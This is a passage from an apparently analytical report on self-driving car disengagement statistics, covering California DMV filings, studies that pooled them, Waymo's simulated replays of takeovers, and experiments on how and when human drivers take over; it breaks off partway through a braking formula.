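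| Period | What Apple reported | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | Every takeover and software error | 24,604 | 76,557 | 0.3 |
| July to November 2018 | "Important" ones only | 56,135 | 28 | 2,005 |
| December 2018 to November 2019 | Not explained | 7,544 | 64 | 118 |

MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* compared the new figure of 2,005 miles per disengagement with the old one of 1.1 miles, but the comparison needs two corrections. The 1.1 figure combines seven months of the full count with five months of the narrow one. Under the full count alone, Apple's cars disengaged about once every third of a mile. The two counts also cover different driving. Nobody outside Apple knows how many of the earlier 76,557 events were important, or how many unimportant ones the company left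 out after June.

At around the same time, Apple's cars went from about 1,700 autonomous miles a month to about 11,200, so the software may have improved and the routes may have become easier. But the disengagement rate fell by a factor of about 6,200. Even if those changes had cut the rate tenfold over the summer, the new definition would still have to account for a factor of more than 600.

The full count is weak evidence of what the system got wrong. It included 40,198 manual takeovers. When a driver took over on approaching a construction zone, the event recorded a limit that Apple's engineers had already written into the instructions, and the car had no chance to make a mistake. The remaining 36,359 events were software errors that the system had detected, and their number may partly reflect strict internal checks. The 28 important disengagements are more informative, but two of them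 were collisions in which other motorists hit Apple's cars.

For the following year, AppleInsider's *Apple greatly reduced autonomous vehicle testing in 2019* gives 64 disengagements in 7,544 miles. Waydo had written that Apple expected its future reports to focus on important disengagements. If Apple did that, its rate of important disengagements had risen 17-fold, but if it used a broader definition, the two years' rates aren't comparable. By 2022 Apple was reporting 5,982 disengagements, more than all the other companies in the state combined.

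### Studies that pooled the reports

In *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* (2018), an early study combining the reports, Favarò, Eurich and Nader examined how often cars disengaged, how far they drove between failures and what triggered the events. They described the data, which covered 2014 to 2017, as "fragmented". According to Ward, they found one accident for every 178 disengagements and criticized the wording and structure of the regulation for making the data less useful.

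Banerjee and colleagues used nearly the same data, with 5,328 disengagements over 1,116,605 miles. They built a dictionary of phrases from the companies' descriptions. A program then assigned each disengagement to the cause that shared the most phrases with its description, or marked it as unknown if none matched. In their best-known result, they attributed 64% of all disengagements to machine learning, with about 44% due to perception and 20% to planning and control. Hardware and ordinary software problems made up about a third.

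The 64% covers only four companies, although "all disengagements" suggests a larger group. The published breakdown by company includes only Delphi, Nissan, Tesla, Volkswagen and Waymo, and the researchers excluded Tesla because 98% of its entries had no identifiable cause. The other four filed 1,431 of the 5,328 disengagements, and averaging their machine-learning shares, weighted by each company's number of disengagements, gives 64%. Bosch and Mercedes-Benz, which together filed nearly two-thirds of the total, are not in the breakdown. The share also varied widely among the four companies, with machine learning accounting for 88% of Delphi's disengagements and 3% of Volkswagen's.

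The result also depends on how a study classifies takeovers blamed on other road users. Waymo attributed some disengagements to "a recklessly behaving road user". Banerjee and colleagues classified these under machine learning, on the grounds that a car should recognize and cope with its surroundings. That is a defensible engineering standard, but it counts takeovers that Waymo blamed on other road users as faults in the car. Khan and colleagues later put other road users and outside conditions in a separate category.

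*Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements* (Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, 2020) started with a larger pool, the 159,840 disengagements filed between September 2014 and November 2018, but had to discard most of it. About 147,000 came from two companies, which Zhang and colleagues identify as Apple and Uber. Both had labelled every driver-initiated event "operator takeover", so there was no variation for a statistical model to work with. Boggs and colleagues also excluded planned tests, events in parking facilities, cases with an unclear cause or initiator, and cases where the car had left its operational design domain. That left 5,731 disengagements, 3.6% of the total.

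Drivers initiated 75% of these disengagements. Planning problems were the most common cause at 35%, followed by hardware and software at 26%, perception at 21%, the environment and other road users at 12%, and control at 7%. The researchers then fitted a logit model to estimate how each factor changed the odds that the system, rather than the driver, initiated a disengagement. Hardware, software and planning problems raised those odds, and each additional month of testing raised them slightly.

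Boggs and colleagues report in their findings that disengagements on streets were less likely than those on freeways to be initiated by the system rather than the driver, although they state the opposite in their list of highlights. Their model compares disengagements with one another and leaves out the miles without any, so the finding can't support Ward's conclusion that city streets pose fewer unforeseen challenges for these cars. A city could produce ten times as many disengagements per mile as a freeway, and the model would not capture that difference.

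Zhang and colleagues extended the data to 2020 and replaced the phrase dictionary with a neural language model. They trained it on general text, then on sentences with marked causes and effects, and finally on disengagement descriptions that student workers labelled. They found that drivers initiated more than 80% of the disengagements and that errors in the driving system led to more than 75%.

Before the analysis, the researchers removed all reports from Apple and Uber and any report with a description shorter than five words, which left 14,282. The length filter reduces noise, but it also excludes companies that write briefly. It would remove "Planner not ready" and "Follower Output Invalid", which describe failures inside the software. The filter may therefore have changed the mix of causes that the researchers set out to measure.

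### Faults and poor decisions

Khan and colleagues summarize a study of the 2021 reports that addresses more directly whether takeovers point to broken parts or bad driving. Of the more than 2,500 disengagements it classified, 14% were caused by faults and 69% by "functional insufficiencies". In these, nothing has malfunctioned, but the car, for example, misses an object or wrongly predicts where another car is going. The cause was unclear in another 9%, and in the remaining 8% the system had correctly switched itself off without any hazard.

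Among the insufficiencies, half were errors in the car's picture of the world and 43% were errors in its planned motion. The researchers also watched more than ten hours of publicly available road-test videos and found a similar pattern, which gives the result some support beyond the companies' own reports. But they counted a fault only when a company clearly reported one, so a crash in the planning software that a company described as a "planning issue" would have been included in the 69%.

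Other studies also found that technical faults accounted for a minority of disengagements. Hardware and software problems made up about 34% of the disengagements that Banerjee and colleagues classified, 26% of those in the Boggs study and 17% in the study by Khan and colleagues. The categories don't match exactly, and some companies' figures are quite different, but the agreement across periods and methods makes this one of the better-supported findings from the reports. If it is right, most reported disengagements happened without a hardware or software fault. Many of those still involved errors, such as failing to see a car, and the reports can't be used to determine how many were disagreements about what a good driver would have done.

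### The federal study of 2022 and 2023

Khan and colleagues analysed 8,216 disengagements from 2022 and 6,562 from 2023. Their data were the most orderly, because by then every company used the same form. Drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements, in some cases out of caution, so that figure can't be used to estimate how often the system was wrong.

Only 542 of the 14,778 descriptions, or about 4%, were distinct. Bosch contributed 137 of the 304 distinct descriptions in 2023. The researchers read each distinct description, assigned it a cause, and applied that cause to every report with the same wording. One judgment about a stock phrase could determine the cause assigned to hundreds of disengagements.

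The repetition also made automatic classification look better than it was. Khan and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Pro examples from 2022 and asked it to sort the 2023 reports. Gemini matched the human labels for 95% of the reports but only 74% to 78% of the distinct descriptions. If a model learns one common phrase, it gets every copy right. Two older methods matched only 34% and 49% of the distinct descriptions.

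Among the two years' reports with a known cause, the most common cause was prediction (a wrong estimate of what another road user would do), at 24%. Planning followed at 21%, then perception and system problems at 17% each, control at 11% and localization (the car's estimate of its own position) at 9%.

The yearly figures behind these averages vary widely. Planning fell from 30% of reports in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while prediction rose from 19% to 30% and system problems from 11% to 24%. Among disengagements with a listed location, the share on streets fell from about 60% to 24%. Companies joined and left, drove on different roads and altered their software, and some changed the prompts from which their drivers chose a description, so these shifts don't mean that California's cars developed different weaknesses within a year.

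Prediction was the leading cause of disengagements in the federal study largely because of Apple's reports. Apple filed 73% of all reports in 2022 and attributed 25% of its own to prediction. In 2023 it filed 49% and attributed 60% of its own to prediction. These account for about 3,400 of the 3,514 prediction reports in the data set. Without Apple, prediction drops from 24% of known causes to about 2%.

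Ward's analysis of the 2023 reports probably has the same problem. Ward extracted 312 distinct descriptions, used an algorithm to sort them into eight clusters by vocabulary, and then counted the reports in each cluster. More than half of the reports were in a cluster about cars departing from expected safe behaviour. The stated cause in 1,926 of those was an incorrect prediction that led to a poor motion plan. Apple filed about 1,900 prediction reports that year, so the largest specific problem Ward found may be little more than Apple's template wording.

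A change in what one company reports can shift the share of disengagements initiated by drivers more than several years of technical progress. Drivers initiated 53% of Apple's disengagements in its full count for 2017 and 2018, but only 12 of the 64 it reported in 2019, or 19%. Across the pooled studies, the share appears to rise steadily, from 75% to more than 80% and then 86%.

### Rankings and trends

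These differences invalidate rankings of the companies. The 2019 figures in AppleInsider's article run from 0.06 disengagements per 1,000 miles at Baidu, the Chinese technology company, to 1,620 at Toyota, a 27,000-fold difference. Toyota's figure came from six cars that drove a total of 1,817 miles. Neither software quality nor road difficulty could plausibly explain a gap that large. The ranking mostly reflects how narrowly each company counted disengagements and what it used its permit for.

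Very good rates are also less reliable because they rest on few events. Templeton, in *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, notes that AutoX, another developer, went from 20,000 to 50,000 miles per disengagement in a year. AutoX drove far fewer miles than the leading companies and stayed out of downtown San Francisco, and Templeton did not know whether it had kept the same counting method. At one disengagement every 50,000 miles, a small fleet may have only one or two in a year, and one more could cut its miles per disengagement by a half or a third.

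Industry-wide trends are not much better. Banerjee and colleagues found that disengagements per mile fell as cumulative miles rose, with a correlation of −0.87 on logarithmic scales. They combined all the companies, and Waymo, which drove more than 90% of the miles, was also the company that filtered its takeovers through simulation. The correlation therefore partly reflects a difference between Waymo and the other companies. Skokan and Mareček (2025), in *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?*, also found that reported disengagements fell while distances grew. They see this as possible evidence of better technology but conclude that inconsistent reporting and different ODDs prevent direct comparison.

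The California DMV released the last reports, covering more than 9 million test miles, in February 2026. The announcement gave no figures for individual companies, and the DMV said the reports were not designed to compare companies.

Comparisons within one company are more promising if it kept its definition, forms and type of driving roughly constant. Motional, a robotaxi developer, attributed 90% of its 135 disengagements in 2022 to system problems, and 95% of its 593 in 2023. The share held steady while the count more than quadrupled, which suggests a persistent problem with hardware or software, or at least that Motional kept describing its problems that way. Waymo's share for control problems was also stable, at 54% in 2022 and 51% in 2023, while its share for perception fell from 45% to 25%. That fall could be a real improvement, though Waymo filed only 163 reports in 2022 and 212 in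 2023.

Planning and prediction together rose from 57% of Apple's reports to 68%, but their separate shares changed much more. Planning fell from 32% to 8%, while prediction rose from 25% to 60%. The two are hard to separate because a car that pulls out in front of another may have predicted the other car's path badly or planned its own badly, and a short description may not show which. Broad categories are probably safer than narrow ones for following a company over time, since a new prompt can easily move a report from planning to prediction but is less likely to turn either into a hardware fault.

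Waymo has the most useful long record of disengagement rates. It drove about 1,240 miles per disengagement in the period to November 2015, 5,130 in the following year, about 11,000 in 2018 and about 12,500 in 2019. Waymo reported that most of its California driving in 2016 was on suburban streets in and around Mountain View, so the early improvement is unlikely to come from a move to freeways. The company drove enough miles that chance had little effect on these rates, but throughout these years it used simulated replays to decide which takeovers to report. How much of the trend reflects better driving therefore depends on how accurate those replays were.

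## Replaying takeovers in simulation

When a safety driver takes over, nobody sees what the software would have done next, so engineers estimate it with a counterfactual simulation. Waymo has used these simulations to find faults in its software and to decide which takeovers to report. Schwall and colleagues explain the method in detail.

### How a replay works

The replay starts at the moment of the takeover. Waymo loads the car's recorded position, orientation, speed and acceleration into a simulator, along with its sensor recordings, and lets the self-driving software keep driving for a few seconds. For its published results, Waymo used the software version that was in the car at the time. Its engineers had since used the same takeovers to improve the software, so testing the newest version on them would have been misleading.

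In the crosswalk example, the replay shows the software slowing the car considerably for the pedestrian who is not crossing, then driving on.

Waymo then checks whether the car's simulated path overlaps with anyone else's recorded path. At the crosswalk, it might well overlap with the path of the vehicle behind, which never braked because the safety driver's takeover made braking unnecessary. If the simulator replays that vehicle exactly as recorded, the vehicle may drive into the back of the slowing Waymo car.

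A real driver would probably have braked, so Waymo replaces the recorded path with a predicted one. In its model, the driver behind notices that the car ahead is doing something unexpected and, after a delay, brakes or swerves within physical limits. Waymo has separate models for heavy trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and calibrated its models on data from real collisions and near-collisions. If the modelled driver stops in time, the replay ends without contact.

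If the simulation still ends in contact, Waymo grades its severity by the object struck and the speed and angle of impact. The grades come from ISO 26262 and run from S0, where nobody is likely to be hurt, to S3, where critical injuries are possible. A contact reaches S1 when the chance of at least a minor injury is 10% or more.

### Results from 2015 and 2019

Google's filing for the 14 months to November 2015 covered 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles on California roads. Drivers initiated 69 of them for safety reasons. In Google's simulated replays, 13 of these would have ended in contact, or about one every 33,000 miles. Google reported the other 56 too, so it evidently did not treat contact as the only sign of a safety problem.

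Schwall and colleagues examined data from 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it in 2019 with a safety driver. They counted every contact, however slight, and found 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled (crossing or turning vehicles) | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
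| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist running into the Waymo car | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **18** | **29** |

Two of the 29 were real collisions that happened after a takeover and would have been somewhat worse without it. If the replays are right, safety drivers avoided contact in the other 27. Sixteen of the simulated contacts were S0 and the other 13 were S1, five of them severe enough to set off an airbag.

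The actual and simulated columns differ partly because a safety driver can do little about some collisions. In most of the actual contacts, another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo car that had stopped or was moving slowly. Taking the wheel rarely helps in these cases, but it can help when somebody pulls out of a side road.

Schwall and colleagues stress that nearly all the contacts involved a traffic violation or other mistake by another road user, but this doesn't settle whether the software also did something wrong. In one simulated contact, a car was driving towards the Waymo vehicle at night, in the Waymo vehicle's lane. The software braked to a full stop, and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour. The software could perhaps have steered out of the way, but it is hard to see what else it should have done differently.

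Four other simulated contacts are more revealing. In each, the Waymo car was slowing to turn right with its signal on, and a driver behind tried to pass it on the right. The safety driver took over every time, but in the replays the software made the turn and the cars collided. Most people would blame the other driver, but the safety drivers avoided collisions that the software would have had. Because the pattern recurred four times, it also gives engineers a specific problem to work on.

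### All takeovers and reported takeovers

Schwall and colleagues found no simulated contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements. They don't give the total, but if the 29 simulated contacts are less than 0.1% of it, there were more than 29,000 disengagements. Over 6.1 million miles, that is at least one every 210 miles or so.

Claims Journal gives Waymo's reported rate in California for the same year as one disengagement every 13,219 miles. (The figure of 12,500 miles comes from rounding this rate to 0.08 per 1,000 miles.) Waymo's rate in Phoenix, counting every disengagement, was therefore at least 60 times its reported rate in California.

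This ratio is an inference, and the two figures behind it come from different roads and use different definitions of a disengagement (Waymo's is broad and California's is narrow). It is therefore not evidence that Waymo broke the rule. Waymo's *Disengagement Report* (2016) lists 124 of the year's many thousands of disengagements, a similar gap within the company's own records.

The 99.9% figure is weak evidence about safety drivers' judgment because the total includes disengagements at the end of a drive, which could hardly have led to a collision. In Google's earlier results, 19% of the safety-related takeovers led to simulated contact. The two percentages differ so much mainly because Google had already excluded routine takeovers.

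### How other drivers would have reacted

Predicting other people's reactions is the weakest step. For its published results, Waymo used models that always give the same response to the same situation. These models are simple and transparent, but they ignore differences between drivers.

Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed, v, with the second g seconds behind the first, and both brake equally hard to a stop. The second car starts v × g behind and travels an extra v × r during its driver's reaction time, r, so the cars touch only if r is greater than g. If the gap is 1.5 seconds and the model's driver always reacts in 1 second, the replay never ends in a collision. But if 2% of real drivers would take longer than 1.5 seconds, a thousand such encounters would produce about 20 collisions. The replay can also overestimate collisions. With a gap of 0.9 seconds, it would end in a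 collision every time, though some real drivers would react quickly enough to avoid one.

Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of their simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and that some encounters that were harmless in simulation might have ended in a crash if the other driver had been distracted. If even one in a thousand of the more than 29,000 disengagements were wrongly cleared, the analysis would miss about as many contacts as Waymo found. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because most disengagements were routine.

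The order of the steps also favours the software. Waymo models another road user's reaction only if the paths overlap, so this step can rule out a suspected collision but is very unlikely to find a new one. Suppose a safety driver swerves and a driver in the next lane moves away in response. In the replay, the Waymo car doesn't swerve, but the other driver still moves away as recorded. If that movement kept the paths apart, the replay will miss a possible collision.

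Recent research confirms that simulations need to model how other vehicles react. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four driving systems in scenes rebuilt from real recordings. They ran 656 episodes twice, first with the other vehicles following their recorded paths and then with vehicles that could react. Collisions that were not the tested system's fault fell from 195 to 9. Of the 195, 98% were rear-end collisions, like the false one at the crosswalk. Collisions that were the system's fault rose from 113 to 139, which could be due to chance.

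The missing collisions were not necessarily all false, because simulated drivers may be too good at avoiding crashes. Li and colleagues used a standard formula, the intelligent driver model, to make vehicles brake for obstacles. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), a study of how cars follow one another, tried the same formula with its default settings and got no collisions, because the simulated drivers kept such large gaps. In *Apollo World* (2026), Baidu's World Model Team trained its simulated road users partly by penalising collisions. Li and colleagues describe the match between their reactive traffic and real driving as "untested".

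The result also depends on how the other road users are assumed to drive, and in *Apollo World* engineers can make them more conservative or more aggressive. Waymo's replays should be less sensitive to this choice than long simulations because they last only seconds and start from a real situation. But a company that simulated alert, cautious drivers would still make its software look safer.

Unusual behaviour causes many crashes and is particularly hard to model. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compared two models of random variation in driving. A Gaussian model, which makes extreme behaviour very rare, produced far fewer crashes than happen on real roads, while a model that made extremes more common came close to the real rate.

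### Waymo's defence of the method

Waymo (2020) argues in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* that these replays are highly credible because the software was actually driving for the vast majority of the time. The simulator has to model only the moments after each takeover, whereas in a fully simulated drive it would have to stay accurate for much longer.

Waymo also checks its simulator on closed courses. For example, if a replay includes hard braking, engineers can have a real car brake in the same way and compare the two. The comparison is good evidence of how the Waymo car moves, but it can't show how other people on the road would react when surprised. Waymo acknowledges "a fair degree of uncertainty" about human reactions and says it also uses models that cover a range of responses. Schwall and colleagues call the replays "informative, but not definitive".

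Outsiders cannot judge how informative Waymo's simulated replays of takeovers are, because the reaction models they use are proprietary and Waymo benefits when the results suggest its software was not at fault. The same is true of its replay of the 2018 motorcycle crash in Mountain View.

A company could check its simulator by replaying moments when nobody took over. It would start the simulator from each one, let it predict the next few seconds, and compare the prediction with what the car and everyone around it did. Repeating this for thousands of moments would show how often the simulator was wrong. Close calls would be the most informative, but they are also the rarest.

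Researchers seldom test the whole chain from simulated scene to safety result. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests. It distinguishes false confidence, where a simulator misses failures that would happen on the road, from false alarms, where a simulator produces failures that would not happen on the road. About 94% of the studies reported some kind of validation or measurement, but only 61 studies measured more than one of four things: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. A study can therefore validate its simulated camera images without validating its simulated crashes.

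### Simulators learned from data

Several companies now use world models, which are neural networks that learn from recorded drives to generate what a car's sensors would record next. In an ordinary replay, the images from after the takeover come from the path the human drove, so they become less accurate as the simulated car moves away from that path. A world model could help by generating the view from the simulated car's path.

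But a plausible view may not show what would have happened. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recording in which a red car comes out of a side street. If the test car had accelerated instead, the red car would still have appeared over such a short time. A world model that receives only the earlier footage and the new path has no information about the red car, so it may generate a realistic video of an empty junction.

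Each real drive happens only once, so its recording can't show what would have happened after a different action. Zhang, Cui and colleagues therefore used a conventional simulator, in which they could rerun the same events with a different action. Two world models failed to reproduce the simulator's outcomes, but their predictions improved substantially when the researchers gave them evidence from later in the recording. Waymo's method keeps this evidence because it starts with the recorded paths of other road users.

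Simulated traffic can match the statistics of real traffic and still react implausibly when the test car does something different. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this statistical match from "counterfactual validity", which means reacting plausibly to such changes. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) examined SMART, a learned traffic model that had the highest realism score on a standard benchmark. In one simulated junction, its left-turning cars failed to yield to oncoming traffic, and several collided within two seconds. A replay with such drivers could produce a crash that real drivers would have avoided, and engineers could blame the tested software for it.

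Li and colleagues partly address this problem by marking when a simulation has moved too far from its recording. They measured how well driving systems detected objects as the simulated car left the recorded path, and set limits of 2 or 3 metres sideways and 10 degrees of turn. Of the collisions that were the tested system's fault, 64% happened within those limits. They reported the rest separately, because the software might have been reacting to a faulty image.

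*X-World 1.6* (2026) describes another learned simulator, in which replays begin with a stretch of recording from before the event so that the software has time to perceive and respond. Engineers then check whether the original failure happens again. If a car braked sharply for no reason on the road but drives smoothly in the replay, the simulation probably differs in some way from what the car encountered.

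### Poor driving without contact

Even a perfect simulator would miss many errors if it counted only contacts. When the driver behind brakes in time, the crosswalk replay is counted among the 99.9% without contact, even though the Waymo car made that driver brake for somebody who wasn't crossing.

Schwall and colleagues say Waymo also checks its replays for near misses, but their published results cover only contacts. The replays are too short to show a car hesitating at a junction for half a minute. In its 2016 report, Waymo attributed 30 of its 124 reported disengagements to an "unwanted maneuver of the vehicle", which can include bad driving with nothing nearby to hit.

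An event can also get a low severity grade even if the car drove poorly. In the three Phoenix events involving a pedestrian or cyclist, all graded S0, the Waymo car slowed and stopped, and the person ran into its right side at low speed. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that the car may have stopped in a way the person did not expect, and stress that driving predictably is important.

Some newer studies measure the driving itself. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* records the smallest gap between two cars in each simulation, so a near miss counts for more than a comfortable stop. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) tested six versions of a driving system for hazardous lane changes and late deceleration. The versions ranked in the same order in the company's learned simulator as in real vehicles, with correlations of −0.88 for lane changes and −0.84 for deceleration. (The minus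 signs presumably mean that a higher simulator score went with fewer problems on the road.)

Six versions are too few to establish how strong the relationship is. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the second correlation runs from about −0.98 to −0.09. A simulator may rank software versions correctly on average but be wrong about a particular takeover. Engineers still have to decide when a deceleration counts as late, which requires judging how a competent person would have driven.

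## Why and when people take over: experiments and road observation

We judge whether a car braked too late by comparing it with a competent person, but people are not a fixed standard. The same driver may take over early one day and late another, depending on what they expect of the car. Researchers have looked for the causes in driving simulators, on test tracks and on public roads. Some measured how long people take to act, and others measured whether they act at all. These measures are not interchangeable, because a driver who responds slowly to an alarm does not necessarily have a high threshold for taking over.

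### How long people take

Takeover time is the interval from an alert by the car or a dangerous event on the road to the driver's first action, such as braking or steering. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, almost all of them in simulators. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

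To estimate what causes the differences, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment.

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 s |
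| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Getting a request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound instead of by visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

The effect of available time is the most relevant to thresholds. Drivers with more time are just as able to grab the wheel, but they wait because they don't have to act yet. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish a driver's ability to take over from the motivation to do so, and a measured takeover time reflects both. Workload seems to matter mainly when it occupies the eyes or hands. Listening tasks and mentally demanding tasks had no significant effect of their own, and age had no consistent effect.

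The average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. Takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. A distraction that adds a second to the average therefore probably adds more than a second for drivers who were already slow.

The researchers could not include time on task or drowsiness because too few studies recorded them. Time on task is the largest gap in this evidence for understanding safety drivers, who may supervise a car for hours. The researchers also included only situations in which the driver had to take over, so their results can't show how often people take over needlessly.

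A newer meta-analysis of 51 studies, Sekadakis and Yannis's *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* (2025), also found that alerts shorten takeover times and that drivers given more time take longer. But it associated urgent requests with 36.7% longer takeover times, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster in urgent situations (2.25 seconds on average, against 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency). The two analyses also disagree about traffic, which sped drivers up in the newer one and slowed them down in the older one. Such disagreements can arise because experiments with urgent takeovers may also differ from others in their roads, alerts and tasks.

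Takeover time is also a poor measure of takeover quality. Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving, more wandering within the lane and moderately more crashes. Drivers who took over quickly may have acted before they understood the scene, or the situation may have been dangerous enough to cause both the quick takeover and the crash.

### Trust and whether people act

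Drivers' trust in the automation can affect how quickly they take over, even when the car behaves the same way. Before a 17-minute simulated highway drive, researchers gave forty people information that either raised or lowered their trust in the automation. In the one situation that required a takeover, the higher-trust group took 1.15 seconds longer on average to take over. Six people in that group hit the obstacle, compared with none in the other group.

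The same experiment included two situations in which a takeover was optional. The trusting group's odds of taking over in these were reportedly 3.65 and 5 times higher, whereas they should have been lower if trust simply raised the threshold for taking over. Trust may therefore affect optional and necessary takeovers differently, which would make it hard to correct a takeover count for trust with a single adjustment.

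Surveys show the expected pattern, though they measure only what people think they would do. *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China* reports that, among 277 drivers surveyed in Hefei, those who considered automated driving useful and easy to use were less inclined to take over on difficult roads or in bad weather.

Test-track experiments can reveal missed takeovers, because the experimenters know that a hazard is there. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), drivers supervised a highly reliable car for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, neither of which the automation would avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits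 and their own responsibility, but neither measure prevented these crashes. The drivers who crashed apparently expected the car to avoid the object.

The opposite mistake is to interrupt a car that is doing the right thing. Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023), in *Do you trust me?*, tested this with a car that seemed to drive itself, though an experimenter controlled it from the back seat. After about two hours on public roads, participants went to a test track, where the car braked or swerved to avoid a cardboard box. Of the 34 participants with usable video, only two intervened. About a third reached for the steering wheel but did not take over.

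Two out of 34 is 6%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 20%. Participants also knew that the person behind them had a second set of controls, which may have relaxed them. Britten and colleagues cite simulator studies with much higher rates. In one, drivers interrupted emergency braking between 15.7% and 25.5% of the time. In another, more than half intervened when the car began a manoeuvre meant to bring it to a safe state. The rate of needless takeovers therefore depends heavily on what the car is doing and how the experimenters set up the study.

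### Reaction times in the early California reports

California's early disengagement reports included reaction times, which the DMV defined as the time between an alert about a technology failure and the test driver taking manual control. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact times in the first set of reports, and *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) found a mean of about 0.83 seconds for both companies. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) says that studies of the reports from 2015 to 2017 produced averages between 0.83 and 0.87 seconds.

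That is less than a third of the simulator average. Safety drivers were watching the road and expecting trouble, while many simulator participants were reading or holding a phone. The safety drivers reacted about as quickly as people braking in ordinary test cars, who took 0.82 seconds in an earlier experiment that Dixit and colleagues cite. But the reaction times were measured from an alert. When a driver takes over on their own initiative, there is no alert to measure from, so these figures can't show how long the driver took to notice the problem.

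Dixit and colleagues also expected drivers to grow more trusting, and so react more slowly, as a company accumulated miles. Reaction times did rise with miles, with correlations of 0.122 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.161 for Google. Both were statistically significant, but squaring them shows that accumulated miles accounted for only about 1.5% and 2.6% of the variation in reaction times. Growing trust could explain the rise, but the software may also have begun to give earlier, less urgent warnings, which would let an equally alert driver take longer to respond.

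Their other evidence was that months with more system-initiated disengagements per mile also had more driver-initiated ones, with a correlation of 0.73. They concluded that drivers who see the system fail become quicker to overrule it. That is plausible, but poor software or difficult roads would raise both rates without any change in trust. The correlation also seems to combine months from both companies, whose rates were about 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles for Google and 980 for Mercedes-Benz. If so, that difference alone could produce much of the correlation.

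Later reports support the trust explanation less well than they first appear to. Ward describes a study of data up to 2019 in which system-initiated disengagements became rarer with experience, but the rate of driver-initiated ones stayed high. Ward considers this consistent with the work of Dixit and colleagues, since both suggest that people distrust the cars. But if drivers form their trust by watching the system fail, fewer failures should have led to fewer takeovers.

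### Takeovers on real roads

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, by Yuhang Wang and Hao Zhou of the University of South Florida, covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using Level 2 assistance systems. The researchers made some of the recordings while driving around Tampa, and volunteers contributed others. All the cars carried equipment based on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. This equipment either drove the car or recorded what the manufacturer's system did. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the assistance switched off.

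Most of the takeovers had little to do with disagreement between the driver and the system. Drivers were turning in 4,192 clips, stopping for a traffic light or sign in 3,090 and changing lanes in 2,581, which together make up 60% of the total. A raw count of takeovers would therefore mostly measure how often people made these maneuvers. Wang and Zhou removed these clips and a few unclear ones, leaving 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle.

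In about two-thirds of disengagements with braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds, and it depends partly on how each car detects a driver's input. Still, a simulated replay that starts at the logged moment of disengagement may begin after the driver has already braked or steered.

The danger often increased after the human took control. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Because brakes take time to slow a car, these results don't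 mean that the drivers made things worse, and a reviewer can't judge a takeover by whether the situation improved immediately.

The researchers also reviewed 749 cases selected for small safety margins, unusual motion or strong driver responses. In 43% the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path, and in 11% another vehicle had suddenly cut in. In 97 of the 323 rapid approaches, the vehicle ahead was plainly visible on video but was missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. These cases look most like machine errors, although the recordings can't show whether the driving system itself failed to detect the vehicle.

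To find out whether drivers take over when the car departs from human driving, Wang and Zhou built a model of how people brake. It uses looming, which is the closing speed divided by the gap, or the inverse of time to collision. They fitted the model to 822 cases in which drivers had just taken over and continued to follow the same vehicle. Leaving out a delay of about a third of a second, the result was

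braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^−0.22 × looming,

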